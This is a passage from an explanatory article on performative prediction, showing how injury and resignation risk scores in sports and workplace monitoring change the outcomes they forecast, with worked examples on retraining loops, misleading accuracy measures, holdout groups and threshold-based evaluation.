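# Predictive models that change the behavior they predict in workplace monitoring

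## How a forecast about a worker changes what happens

A risk score is a statistical model's estimate of the chance that a person will experience a future event, such as an injury, burnout or a resignation. Sports teams and employers compute these scores so that somebody can act before the event happens, but the scores are hard to study because the action can change the outcome. A weather forecast doesn't affect whether it rains, but a forecast that a midfielder will tear a hamstring this week may lead the coach to rest the midfielder, which can prevent the injury.

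Machine-learning researchers use the term performative prediction for a prediction that changes the outcome or the data it is about once someone announces it or acts on it. A self-defeating prediction makes the predicted event less likely, as with the rested midfielder. A self-fulfilling prediction makes it more likely, as when a manager learns that an employee will probably quit and stops offering her good projects, and she quits as a result.

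Monitoring at work is common enough to supply data for many such forecasts. An OECD survey of employers found that 90% of firms in the United States use at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. Some of those tools involve no AI, and a tool that logs hours need not predict anything about a worker, so the figure is only weak evidence of how common forecasting is.

### From sensor to decision

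The National Football League (NFL) runs an injury-prediction system called Digital Athlete, developed with Amazon Web Services. *The NFL has a playbook for AI* (Snow, 2026) lists its inputs as tracking data from chips in shoulder pads, video that follows 29 points on each player's body 60 times a second, practice loads, injury records and field conditions. According to the NFL's *Advancing Player Health and Safety with the Digital Athlete*, all 32 clubs can see daily training volume and injury risk through a portal, and coaches and training staff use this information to set each player's training and recovery. An office version would follow the same steps with more ordinary inputs, such as answers to a wellbeing questionnaire, sick days and years since the last promotion.

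The model is a rule that analysts fit to past cases. They take records of people whose outcome they already know, find the patterns of load or absence that tended to come before the event, and use them to estimate the probability of that event for a new person.

To act on a predicted probability, an organisation needs a threshold at or above which a club rests a player or an employer offers help. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) argue in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that the threshold should depend on how harmful it would be to intervene unnecessarily or to miss a case that needs intervention. A threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary interventions for each necessary one, and a threshold of 40% means accepting up to three for every two. When asked about surgery for ovarian tumors, clinicians from different countries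 gave thresholds from 5% to 40%. Coaches probably differ at least as much, so the same score can lead to a day off at one club and a full practice at another.

People then decide how to act on the score. They weigh it against other considerations, so its effect depends on who they are. Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade outlet, reports that Tyler Williams, who heads health and performance at the Minnesota Vikings, said the data can help him persuade a player to take a day off or a coach to lighten practice, and that they sometimes support pushing the team harder.

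Analysts often judge such a model by four measures. Suppose a model flags 20 of 100 workers for scoring above a threshold, and 10 of the 100 later get hurt, including 8 of those flagged. In this example, sensitivity is the share of injured workers whom the model flagged (8 out of 10), and precision is the share of flagged workers who got hurt (8 out of 20). Calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so in a well-calibrated model about one in five workers with a score of 0.20 gets hurt. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random injured worker above a random uninjured one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC depends only on the order of the scores. As Van Calster and colleagues point out, dividing every probability by 100 would leave it unchanged, although no worker would then reach any sensible threshold.

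All four measures compare the scores with what happened afterwards. That works as long as the scores had no hand in what happened.

### Three routes from the score to the world

The most obvious way for a forecast to change what happens is for someone with authority to act on it. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) studies this case and notes that accuracy becomes a paradoxical notion when predictions determine interventions and those interventions influence outcomes. Its example, which *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) also uses, is of American school districts that predict each student's chance of graduating and give extra help to students whose chance looks low, hoping to prove those predictions wrong.

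Acting on a forecast can also make it come true. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) compares two hospital models. One estimates the risk that a discharged patient will be readmitted, and a high score leads to follow-up care that may prevent the readmission. The other estimates the risk of death, and a high score may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies. Both effects occur in workplaces, where a manager may respond to a high resignation score by offering a raise, which encourages the worker to stay, or by treating the worker coldly, which encourages them to leave.

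A score can also change what happens without a manager's involvement, because the person who hears it reacts. An athlete who learns that today's injury risk is high might warm up for longer, or might run stiffly out of fear. The score alone doesn't determine which reaction will follow. Psychologists have long studied a related phenomenon, the Pygmalion effect, in which high expectations lead to better performance. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) cites evidence for it from schools, sports and organizations.

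Finally, people who know that a model is scoring them can change the data it receives. A strategic response is a change in what a monitored person reports or does, made to alter the score. Fybish and Susnjak imagine a patient who exaggerates symptoms at the discharge interview to qualify for extra care. A player afraid of losing a place in the team has the opposite motive and reports sleeping well. After this kind of response, the predicted event can be as likely as before, but the relation the model learned between its inputs and the event may no longer hold. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a family that buys books because a model of student success counts the books in the home.

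The ways a forecast changes what happens need different fixes, and several can occur in one system. In the lending case that Kehrenberg and colleagues discuss, a bank charges risky-looking customers more interest, which makes them more likely to default, and customers also adjust their payment patterns to look safer. Adding the interest rate to the model's inputs might deal with the higher default rate, but not with customers who have learned how to look safer to the model. The workplace equivalent of adding the interest rate is recording every score and every action that followed. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that nobody can reliably predict a new model's effects without recorded predictions. They also show that a record may still not be enough, because when the inputs fully determine the score, its effect can't be separated from theirs without something such as deliberate randomness.

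### An old problem in social science

The economist Morgenstern (1928) argued in *Wirtschaftsprognose* ("economic forecasting") that an authoritative published forecast would set off activity that changed the economy it described. He concluded that forecasting with economic theory and statistics alone was impossible.

The sociologist Robert Merton named the self-fulfilling half of the problem in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He describes an imaginary solvent bank whose depositors rush to withdraw their money after hearing a rumor that it is insolvent, and contrasts it with Halley's comet, whose orbit is unaffected by predictions. He also describes white trade unionists who excluded Black workers from their unions on the ground that Black workers broke strikes. Exclusion left those workers with few other jobs, and many did break strikes. As evidence that the exclusion came first,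 Merton notes that this strikebreaking virtually disappeared in industries where unions had admitted Black workers. He argues that such beliefs last because "the prophet will cite the actual course of events as proof" of having been right. Merton reserved the term for beliefs that start out false, while current usage includes any forecast that makes its event more likely. A footnote mentions the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy" that destroys itself, but does not develop it.

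In 1954, Herbert Simon replied to Morgenstern with an argument about election forecasts, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied with one about prices. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in the survey *Performative Prediction*, retell Simon's argument as a drawing exercise. The horizontal axis of a square shows the published forecast, and the vertical axis shows the outcome it produces, both from 0 to 1. Forecast and outcome are equal along the diagonal. Any line drawn from the left edge to the right edge without lifting the pencil must touch the diagonal somewhere, and at that point the published forecast comes true. Keeping the pencil on the paper stands for the proof's assumption that the outcome responds to the forecast without jumps. The proof doesn't show how to find that point or that the outcome there is desirable.

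### The formal version

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the problem into machine learning. A model has parameters, written θ, such as the weights it places on sleep and workload. Textbook theory assumes that cases come from one fixed distribution, but the paper lets the distribution depend on the model. It defines D(θ) as the mix of inputs and outcomes that appears once an organisation uses the model with parameters θ. D(θ) includes the effects of everything between score and outcome, such as the threshold, the coach's temperament and the player's nerves.

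A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on a single case z. For a yes-or-no event the squared error is a common choice: code an injury as 1 and no injury as 0, subtract the forecast probability, and square the result. Performative risk is the expected loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z comes from D(θ).

"Risk" here means expected error, not the chance of injury. The difficulty is that θ appears twice, so changing the model changes both the forecasts and the cases on which analysts will judge them.

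A model can be good in two senses. A performatively stable model is still the best fit to the data its own use produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk, meaning the lowest error when each model is judged on the data its own use produces. The two coincide if forecasts have no effect on the data, but otherwise they generally differ. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that an analyst can check stability by retraining on current data and seeing whether the model changes. Optimality is harder to check because the analyst would have to know how every other model would have done on the data it would have produced, and nobody has collected those data.

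Organisations usually cope with shifting data by repeatedly retraining their model on the data collected while it was in use. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this process settles on a single stable model if the loss is smooth, if it rises steeply enough on every side of the best fit, and if a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. Specifically, the sensitivity of the data to the model, ε, must be less than γ/β, where γ measures how sharply the loss curves and β measures how fast its slope can change. If any one of these conditions fails, retraining may not settle. Under similar conditions, stable models are also close to optimal ones, and the gap shrinks as the data respond less to the model.

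The framework assumes that the same model always produces the same data. This assumption fails when a club changes its coach or workers slowly learn how the score works, because the data then change while the model's parameters, θ, stay the same. Later researchers have extended the theory to responses that build up over time.

### A worked example

Take a large group of similar players and a single number, the announced injury risk p. Players and coaches respond to it, and the more alarming the number, the more they ease off. Let the true risk q that results be

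q = 0.40 − 0.50p.

The untreated risk, the chance of injury if nobody acts on the forecast, is 0.40. Analysts who learn from data collected before the system existed will announce 0.40. Players ease off, and 20% get hurt. The analysts see that the forecast was too high, retrain on the new season and announce 0.20. Players then ease off less, and 30% get hurt. The next forecasts are 0.30, 0.25 and 0.275, and they converge on 0.267, the only value that the formula returns unchanged. This stable forecast is perfectly calibrated but well below the untreated risk.

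*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) analyses the general form of this loop, in which the outcome is a component independent of the model plus a multiple of the model's prediction. Here the component is 0.40 and the multiple is −0.50. Plain retraining on squared error converges only when the multiple is smaller than 1 in size, and each round multiplies the remaining distance to the stable forecast by that size. Hardt also shows that two retrainings are enough to work out both quantities. The forecast moved from 0.40 to 0.20, a change of −0.20, and then from 0.20 to 0.30, a change of +0.10. Dividing the second change by the first gives −0.50, and 0.20 + 0.50 × 0.40 gives the untreated risk of 0.40. An employer could in principle use this method to work out what would happen if it ignored the scores. However, the method requires the response to stay the same from one season to the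 next, and a single squad has too few injuries for its yearly rates to be reliable enough for this calculation.

The stable forecast does not have the lowest error. For a yes-or-no event, the expected squared error is q(1 − q) + (q − p)². The first term measures how unpredictable the event is and shrinks as the event becomes rare. The second is the penalty for announcing the wrong probability. Substituting the formula for q gives 0.40 − 1.30p + 2p², which is smallest at p = 0.325.

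| Announced risk | True risk that follows | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.267 (stable) | 0.267 | 0.196 |
| 0.325 (optimal) | 0.2375 | 0.189 |
| 0.40 (untreated risk) | 0.20 | 0.200 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.640 |

The optimal forecast overstates the risk by almost nine percentage points. This error makes it slightly less accurate, but the high forecast also frightens players enough to reduce injuries, and a season with fewer injuries is easier to predict, which more than makes up for the error. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the two ways of lowering performative risk learning (fitting the world as it is) and steering (changing the world so that it is easier to predict). On the stable forecast's own data, the forecast of 0.325 does worse than the stable forecast, so all of its advantage comes from steering.

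"Optimal" here means most accurate. A club that cared only about preventing injuries would announce 0.80 and have none, but the forecast would be badly wrong and players would presumably not believe the next one. In this example, the more accurate forecast also leads to fewer injuries than the stable one. That may not hold in other cases, which matters a good deal once somebody rewards the forecaster for accuracy.

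A self-fulfilling score can be calibrated and still do harm. Suppose managers withdraw from employees whom the model marks as likely to leave, so that the resignation rate is q = 0.10 + 0.50p, where p is the predicted probability of leaving. Without the managers' response, one employee in ten would resign. Retraining from a forecast of 0.10 gives 0.15, 0.175 and 0.1875, and approaches 0.20. At 0.20 the forecasts match the resignation rate exactly and the model passes every calibration check, but the system has doubled the number of people who leave. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves more generally that forecasters who may randomize can always find calibrated predictions efficiently, however outcomes respond. This result answers Morgenstern and supplies the method that the 1954 proofs lacked. But a calibrated forecast can still explain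 none of the variation in outcomes and have the highest possible performative risk.

If the players respond more strongly, so that q = 0.60 − 1.20p, a stable forecast still exists, at 0.273. But starting from 0.30, retraining gives 0.24, 0.312, 0.226, 0.329, 0.205 and 0.354. Each forecast lands on the opposite side of the stable value from the last, and a fifth farther away. On the thirteenth retraining the formula gives a negative risk, which has to be treated as zero, and from then on the forecast alternates between 0 and 0.60. When the club announces zero risk, nobody eases off and 60% of players get hurt, so the next season it announces 0.60, everybody eases off and nobody gets hurt. Analysts who looked at either season alone would conclude that the model was badly fitted and needed retraining.

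One remedy is to add a penalty on large predictions to the loss. Analysts normally do this to stop a model from fitting noise, but Hardt shows that it also damps the feedback loop. In the example, a penalty weight of 0.5 makes retraining converge, but to an announced risk of 0.222 when the true risk is 0.333. Someone who knows the strength of the response can correct the underestimate afterwards.

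Thresholds cause a harder problem because they make the response jump. Suppose a club rests every player with a score of 0.30 or more, and rest cuts the risk of injury from 0.40 to 0.10. A forecast of 0.40 leads to rest and an injury rate of 0.10. Retraining then gives a forecast of 0.10, so nobody rests and the rate returns to 0.40. No single forecast is stable, and retraining alternates between the two values forever. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, point to a real example in Wisconsin public schools, where the likelihood of graduation changes abruptly at the score below which students get help. They also cite a proof that, even without jumps, finding a single stable model can be computationally intractable once the response is strong.

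They show that stability returns if the forecaster may randomize over several models. In the resting example, the club could announce an injury risk of 0.30 a third of the time and 0.29 otherwise. Players would then rest a third of the time, the overall injury rate would be 0.30, and no single forecast would have fitted the pooled data noticeably better. Whether a given player rests on a given day would depend on a random draw.

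## Why accuracy after deployment can mislead

Once an organisation acts on its forecasts, the model's accuracy figures reflect both how well the model distinguished between workers and how the organisation's response changed their outcomes. Suppose a model scores 1,000 workers for their risk of injury over the next year and flags 200 of them. Without intervention, 40% of the flagged workers and 5% of the other 800 would get hurt. The model gives each worker their group's percentage as a score, so the scores are correct estimates of risk without intervention. The employer then intervenes to protect the flagged workers and changes nothing for the other 800.

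| Effect on flagged workers | Injuries among the 200 flagged | Injuries among the other 800 | Total | Precision | Sensitivity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (risk stays at 40%) | 80 | 40 | 120 | 40% | 67% | 0.765 |
| Help works (risk falls to 10%) | 20 | 40 | 60 | 10% | 33% | 0.571 |
| Reaction does harm (risk rises to 60%) | 120 | 40 | 160 | 60% | 75% | 0.827 |

AUC counts a pair of workers with the same score as half right. In the top row, the model flagged 66.7% of the injured workers and 13.6% of the uninjured ones (120 of 880), so the AUC is (1 + 0.667 − 0.136)/2, or 0.765.

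When the help works, injuries halve, but the model looks worse on every measure. Nine out of ten flagged workers stay healthy, so the flags look like false alarms, and two thirds of the workers who get hurt had not been flagged. If the help cut the flagged workers' risk further, to 4%, AUC would be 0.482, slightly worse than guessing. When the reaction does harm, perhaps because long rest makes people less fit, 40 more workers get hurt and every measure improves. A program with no effect would leave the figures unchanged, and the analysts might report that the model was still accurate.

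A calibration check can reveal a discrepancy between predicted and actual injury rates, here 40% and 10%, but not its cause. The help given to flagged workers may have lowered their risk. Or their risk without help may have been 10% all along, in which case the model was badly fitted and the help was useless. The records of scores and injuries would look the same either way.

### Retraining on success

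An analyst who took the poor figures as evidence of a bad model would retrain it on data from the year in which the help worked. As with the resting threshold in the previous section, the new model would put the flagged workers' risk at 10%, because the help had reduced their injuries. That is too low to trigger any help, so injuries would go back up from 60 to 120.

An employer that always helps the 200 highest-ranked workers would avoid this problem for a while, because 10% is still more than 5%. But if the help had cut their risk to 4%, retraining would put them at the bottom of the ranking, and the employer would instead help 200 other people who needed it much less.

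Matthew Lenert, Michael Matheny and Colin Walsh warned medical researchers about this in a 2019 paper, "Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless...". Liley, Emerson and colleagues then worked out the mathematics in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020). The original model estimates the risk of people with given characteristics. Its replacement, if analysts fit it to newer records, estimates the risk of the same people when doctors are already acting on the original model. Those estimates are right only while doctors keep using the original, and switching to the replacement ends that. In one of their examples, doctors learn from a score that a drug makes emergency admission more likely, so they take high-risk patients off it. Patients who were on the drug when they were scored then have fewer admissions than before, so a model retrained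 on their records underestimates how dangerous the drug is.

Liley and colleagues also prove that a better method of fitting models can produce worse measured performance than the method it replaces, so an organisation may reject a real improvement.

A simulation of intensive-care patients gives some idea of how large the problem could be. According to HealthDay's *No Universally Effective Model Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting*, a model that predicts death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining, with sensitivity fixed at 90%. (Specificity is the share of people without the event whom the model correctly leaves unflagged.) Using one model can also spoil the data for another. When the researchers built a mortality model after a kidney-injury model had come into use, the mortality model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. Akhil Vaid, one of the researchers, says in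 Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* that the findings apply equally outside health care. The mechanism surely applies, and a club with separate models for injury and fatigue could have the same problem. But the percentages depend on how effective the simulated treatments were, so they are a poor guide to how fast a workplace model would decay.

When a model's predictions lead to harm, retraining on the results has the opposite effect, and analysts are less likely to notice it. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, imagine a hospital that has few machines for oxygenating blood outside the body and refuses them to anyone with a predicted chance of survival below 10%. The model predicts a 9% chance for one group of transplant patients, so the hospital refuses them the treatment and they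 die. After retraining on those deaths, the model predicts 0% for the group. If the treatment later improved, the hospital's data would not show the improvement for this group, because nobody in it receives the treatment any more.

An employer can avoid the retraining problem by keeping the old model in use and adding the new one on top. In the example of the 1,000 workers, the employer would go on helping the 200 flagged workers and treat the new model's 10% as the risk that remains after the help. The new model would then describe the situation in which the employer uses it. Liley and colleagues show that, under simplified conditions, repeating this process brings everyone to roughly the same level of risk. However, the cost of the help has no obvious limit, and the employer has to keep every old model running.

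### When a higher AUC is a bad sign

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, work out when a rise in AUC means harm. Their setting is deliberately simple. People differ in one yes-or-no feature, there is one treatment, and the outcome either happens or doesn't. Before the model arrived, either everybody got the treatment or nobody did. Afterwards, a threshold on the model's score gives it to one of the two groups and not to the other. The mix of people stays the same.

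The paper calls a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays level or rises after deployment, and harmful if the new policy makes the outcome worse for one of the groups. Its main theorem is that some models are both, because only one group's treatment changes and AUC rises when the difference in outcomes between the groups widens. That difference can widen because the better-off group improves or because the worse-off group gets worse. An analyst who knows which group got the treatment before deployment can tell which of these happened.

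| Who gets treatment under the model | Who got it before | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk people | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |
| High-risk people | Everybody | Benefit | Harm |
| Low-risk people | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Low-risk people | Everybody | Harm | Benefit |

The example of the 1,000 workers belongs in the top line, and the paper's own example belongs in the bottom one. A hospital wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with terminal cancer, so it reserves the treatment for those whom a model expects to live longest. These patients have slow-growing tumors, but fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy. Suppose, for illustration, that 70 of 100 patients with slow-growing tumors survive six months with or without treatment, while 50 of 100 patients with fast-growing tumors survive that long with it and 30 without it. Under the new policy,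 20 more patients die within six months, yet AUC rises from 0.604 to 0.700. An employer could make the same mistake by taking a mentoring scheme that was open to all staff and restricting it to those with the best predicted prospects.

Suppose a treatment helps everyone at least a little. If it goes to people at high risk, AUC must fall. So if a club starts resting its high-risk players and AUC holds steady, the club has some reason to doubt that the rest is having any effect. If the treatment goes to people at low risk, AUC cannot fall, and if everyone was treated before, the high-risk people who lose the treatment are worse off. These results hold regardless of how accurate the model was on past data. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models in simulations that did not assume extreme treatment effects, and AUC rose by more than 0.1 for some of those models.

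A second theorem shows that if a model's probabilities are calibrated on the historical data and stay calibrated after people start acting on them, then either nobody's treatment changed or the change made no difference. A useful model of this kind therefore has to lose its calibration. The stable forecast in the previous section isn't a counterexample, because it did not match the historical data.

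Few workplaces meet the assumptions. Coaches were resting some players on their own judgment long before they had scores, so the old policy was neither to rest everybody nor to rest nobody. Real scores take many values, and squads change between seasons. The paper leaves these cases to later work and recommends its table only for checking whether a model already deployed without a proper trial may have done harm.

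### Two misleading comparisons

If an employer can't use accuracy to judge whether a program works, it can count injuries instead, but it is hard to choose what to compare the count with. Tenan and Adams (2024), in *Real-World Evidence in Sport*, illustrate the problem with ten basketball players, five of whom get a new drink before a game. The table of points scored has an empty cell beside every name, for the points the player would have scored in the same game with the other drink. Neither a description of the players nor a forecast can fill those cells, so Tenan and Adams argue that neither should change how a club treats its athletes. People usually fill the cells with last year's figures or with figures from people who went without the treatment, and both can give badly wrong estimates.

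Last year's figures are a misleading baseline because of regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme measurement to be followed by a more ordinary one. If 20 clubs each expect 30 injuries a season and differ only by luck, the unluckiest will typically have around 40. That club is the most likely to buy an injury-forecasting system over the summer. Next season it can again expect 30 even if the system does nothing, and the system will seem to have prevented a quarter of its injuries.

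Individual workers' scores also tend to move back toward the average. If this month's and next month's stress scores have a correlation of 0.6, workers who are 20 points above average this month will be about 12 points above it next month, even if nobody helps them. A well-calibrated risk score already allows for this because it estimates what will happen next, but a raw reading from a questionnaire or a sensor does not. The employer can account for the change by using a comparison group picked by the same rule and at the same time, since that group's scores will fall back too. The comparison group also helps when other policies may have changed in the meantime, a problem with before-and-after comparisons that van Amsterdam and colleagues mention.

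Comparisons of treated and untreated people are subject to confounding by indication, the bias that arises when people are treated because they are at higher risk. Suppose 100 of the 200 flagged workers have sore muscles and a 60% risk of injury without rest, and the other 100 have a 20% risk. Rest halves each worker's risk. A supervisor can see who is sore, and rests 80 of the sore workers and 20 of the others. Among the 100 rested workers, 26 get hurt. Among the 100 who kept working, 28 do. Rest seems to make almost no difference, although it prevented 26 injuries.

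Retraining the model only on flagged workers whom nobody treated would also be misleading. Here it would put the untreated risk at 28% instead of 40%, because the supervisor had already chosen most of the workers in danger for treatment. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) warns against this approach. An organisation that wants an untreated group for retraining has to create one deliberately.

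### Withholding the forecast at random

A holdout group is a randomly chosen set of people whose forecasts are made but not shown or acted on. If the employer splits the 1,000 workers in half at random, each half will have about 100 flagged workers. About 40 of the flagged workers in the holdout half will get hurt, compared with about 10 in the half where the help works. Because the split is random, soreness and luck are about the same in both halves, so the difference of 30 injuries estimates the program's effect. The holdout half also provides a fair test of the model's accuracy and retraining data that the program hasn't affected.

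The number of people needed depends on how well the help works. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in risk from 40% to 10%, by the usual statistical standard, an employer needs about 30 flagged people in each group. A fall from 40% to 30% is probably more realistic, and detecting it takes about 350 in each group. If the model flags one worker in five, the employer needs about 3,500 workers to get those 700 flagged people.

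Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues ask how large a holdout should be when it is used to update a model. A larger holdout makes the new model more accurate but leaves more people without the benefit of a score. Their example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition in pregnancy that aspirin makes less likely. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, they estimate the best holdout size at 10,271, or about 2.6%. A different estimation method gave 13,313, with almost the same expected number of cases, so the exact size matters little. They advise erring on the large side.

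Holdouts are harder for smaller organisations because they take up a larger share of the population. Under common assumptions about how fast a model improves with more data, the best holdout size grows only with the square root of the population. By that rule, a population of 4,000 would need a holdout of about 1,000, or a quarter of the total.

The ethical objection to a holdout is that the people in it go without a warning that might have spared them an injury. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that in many circumstances it is unethical not to have a holdout, because bad predictions then harm the whole population instead of a small part of it. This reply is convincing when the model needs updating and nobody can get the data another way, but it is weaker when an employer has a worker's alarming score on file and withholds it. Their design avoids that situation because nobody calculates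 scores for patients in the holdout, who get the care they would have had without the model. An employer could store the inputs and calculate the scores after the year is over, which gives the same comparison without anyone withholding a known warning.

Holding out individuals works poorly in a team. A coach who sees high scores for half of the squad may lighten practice for everyone, so the holdout players get the treatment too. Randomizing whole teams avoids this, because some coaches have the model and others don't. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider this kind of trial the best way to test whether using a model is safe.

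An experiment across teams needs many players, partly because teammates share a coach and a schedule and so provide less information than the same number of unrelated people. Suppose each team of 25 has five flagged players, and the correlation between teammates' outcomes is 0.05. The experiment then needs 1 + 4 × 0.05 = 1.2 times as many flagged players as it would if their outcomes were independent, so detecting the fall from 40% to 30% would take about 170 teams, and the National Basketball Association has 30. Tenan and Adams doubt that a coach would let staff treat half of a team and give the other half a placebo, and think it even less likely that all the league's owners would agree to an experiment across teams. A large employer with hundreds of similar branches could run a trial more easily. Even there, as Balcarcel and colleagues point out, a trial can take years, and the model may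 be out of date by the time the results are available.

### On either side of a threshold

When flags can't be assigned at random, people just above the threshold can be compared with people just below it. The two groups are almost alike, but only one gets flagged. If outcomes jump at the threshold, the flag is probably the cause. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design.

Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) studied Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*. From 2012, the system estimated each middle-school student's probability of graduating from high school on time, using more than 40 facts about the student, school and district. It also gave each student a risk label, which schools relied on more than the estimate itself. To assign the label, the system took a range of about 0.03 on either side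 of the estimate. Students were labeled high risk if the whole range was below 0.785, low risk if it was all above, and moderate risk if it included 0.785. About 11% of students were labeled high risk and 6% moderate risk. The state advised schools to look at high-risk students first.

The system ranked students well by risk. About 97% of those it rated low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of high-risk students. AUC was 0.80, down from an early estimate of 0.86. A successful program would cause such a drop, but so would changes in the schools or an early estimate that was too optimistic.

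The scores also underestimated students' chances of graduating. Successful help would again have this effect, but the gap between scores and graduation rates was probably too wide for help alone to explain. White students with a graduation rate of 80% had scores of around 0.35, while non-White students with the same graduation rate had scores of around 0.60. A school that helped the lowest-scoring students first would therefore have helped these White students before the non-White students, although both groups were equally likely to drop out.

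To find the effect of the high-risk label, Perdomo and colleagues took students whose upper estimate u (the score plus the margin) was within 0.01 of the threshold and fitted

Y = α + τB + γ(u − 0.785) + βB(u − 0.785).

Y is 1 if the student graduated on time and 0 if not, and B is 1 if u is below the threshold, which means the student got the high-risk label. The terms with γ and β let graduation rise or fall smoothly with the score, at a different rate on each side of the threshold. τ is the remaining jump at the threshold. The method assumes that only the label changes abruptly there.

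| Change of label | Estimated effect on graduation | 95% confidence interval | Students near the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 percentage points | −2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 percentage points | −2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |

Perdomo and colleagues write that a high-risk label ought to be a self-negating prophecy, and the estimates point in that direction. An effect of five points would be large, about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But even with nearly a decade of data from the whole state, both intervals include zero, so the label may have had no effect.

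The design uses only people close to the threshold. Of the roughly 215,000 students in the four groups with known outcomes, fewer than 1% counted towards the estimate for the high-risk label. At the same rate, an employer with 1,000 workers would have about nine. The estimate also applies only at the threshold, not to the students at greatest risk, who were far below it. If workers knew where the threshold was, some might adjust their answers to stay just under it, and they would no longer be comparable with those just over it.

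The design withholds nothing that the threshold doesn't already withhold. It takes little extra work if the organisation has kept the scores, and it works best if decision-makers see the label but not the exact score.

The study gives another reason not to judge a system by its accuracy. Adding facts about individual students to facts about their schools and districts made the predictions slightly better. Yet Perdomo and colleagues argue that choosing whom to help from the school and district facts alone would have raised graduation at least as much as using both. A tenth of the state's dropouts came from five schools. The researchers caution against applying the result to places unlike Wisconsin. Still, if most injuries at a company happen in two warehouses, the employer might do better to fix the warehouses than to score everyone who works in them.

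### Recording actions and modeling untreated risk

The Wisconsin estimate measures the effect of the label, not of tutoring, counseling, or any other response a school might have made. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state neither told schools how to act on the scores nor systematically collected data on what they did. If the label had no effect, nobody can tell whether the help failed or students never received it. A randomized trial of early warning systems in 73 schools, which Perdomo and colleagues describe, is hard to interpret for a similar reason. After a year, schools with a system had slightly less chronic absence than schools without one and no difference in suspensions or low grades, but they had struggled to put the system into practice.

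A log of who received which score, who saw it and what they did next would help distinguish between these explanations. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend measuring how often staff follow a model's recommendations. In the example of the 1,000 workers, suppose 10% of the 200 flagged workers got hurt instead of the predicted 40%. If the log shows that supervisors rested 190 of them, the rest may well have prevented injuries. If supervisors rested only ten, the model probably overestimated the risk. A log costs less than a trial and doesn't require withholding help from anyone, but it adds to the monitoring of workers and supervisors.

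Analysts can also use logged scores in a model that predicts outcomes from people's characteristics and the score they received. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that this can reveal the score's effect if scores come in steps, such as high, moderate and low, and outcomes otherwise vary smoothly with people's characteristics. This method applies the principle of the threshold design to every step at once.

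An organisation can go further and fix the response in advance, so that a given score always leads to the same action. Liley and colleagues suggest this as a way to keep models accurate through retraining, because analysts then know which action each person received. However, the coach or doctor can no longer use their own judgment about how to respond. In medicine, fixing the response may also turn a score into a regulated device, and Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues say that many British risk scores are officially for information only.

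With good records, analysts can try to model untreated risk directly. The model estimates each person's risk of injury with and without rest. The difference, called the uplift, matters more than the risk itself when there isn't enough help for everyone.

One method, inverse probability weighting, counts each worker more than once to represent similar workers who were treated differently. The supervisor left 20 of the 100 sore workers at work, so each of those 20 counts five times, and their 12 injuries become 60. Of the other 100 workers, 80 kept working, so each counts 1.25 times, and their 16 injuries become 20. The total is 80 injuries among 200 workers, so the correct risk without rest is 40%. The same calculation for the rested workers gives 20%. Rest therefore halves the risk, although the unweighted counts were misleadingly close, with 26 injuries among the 100 rested workers and 28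 among the 100 who kept working.

The calculation works only because the records include who was sore. If the supervisor acted on a limp that was never recorded, the weights will be wrong, and nobody will be able to tell from the data. The calculation also requires that some sore workers kept working. If the supervisor had rested all 100, there would be no working sore employees to count five times, and the records could not show what would have happened without rest.

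## Daily injury-risk scores shown to French track athletes

From October 2022 to July 2023, researchers in Saint-Étienne ran IPredict-AI, a study in which competitive track and field athletes could look up their own chance of injury the next day. The athletes, rather than a coach or doctor, decided how to respond, so any effect of the forecast came through them. Dandrieux, Navarro and colleagues (2025), in *Association between the use of daily injury risk estimation feedback (I-REF)*, describe it as the first study of whether giving athletes a machine-learning forecast could help prevent injuries. In their main analysis, they found no significant association between using the forecast and time lost to injury.

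### What the athletes saw

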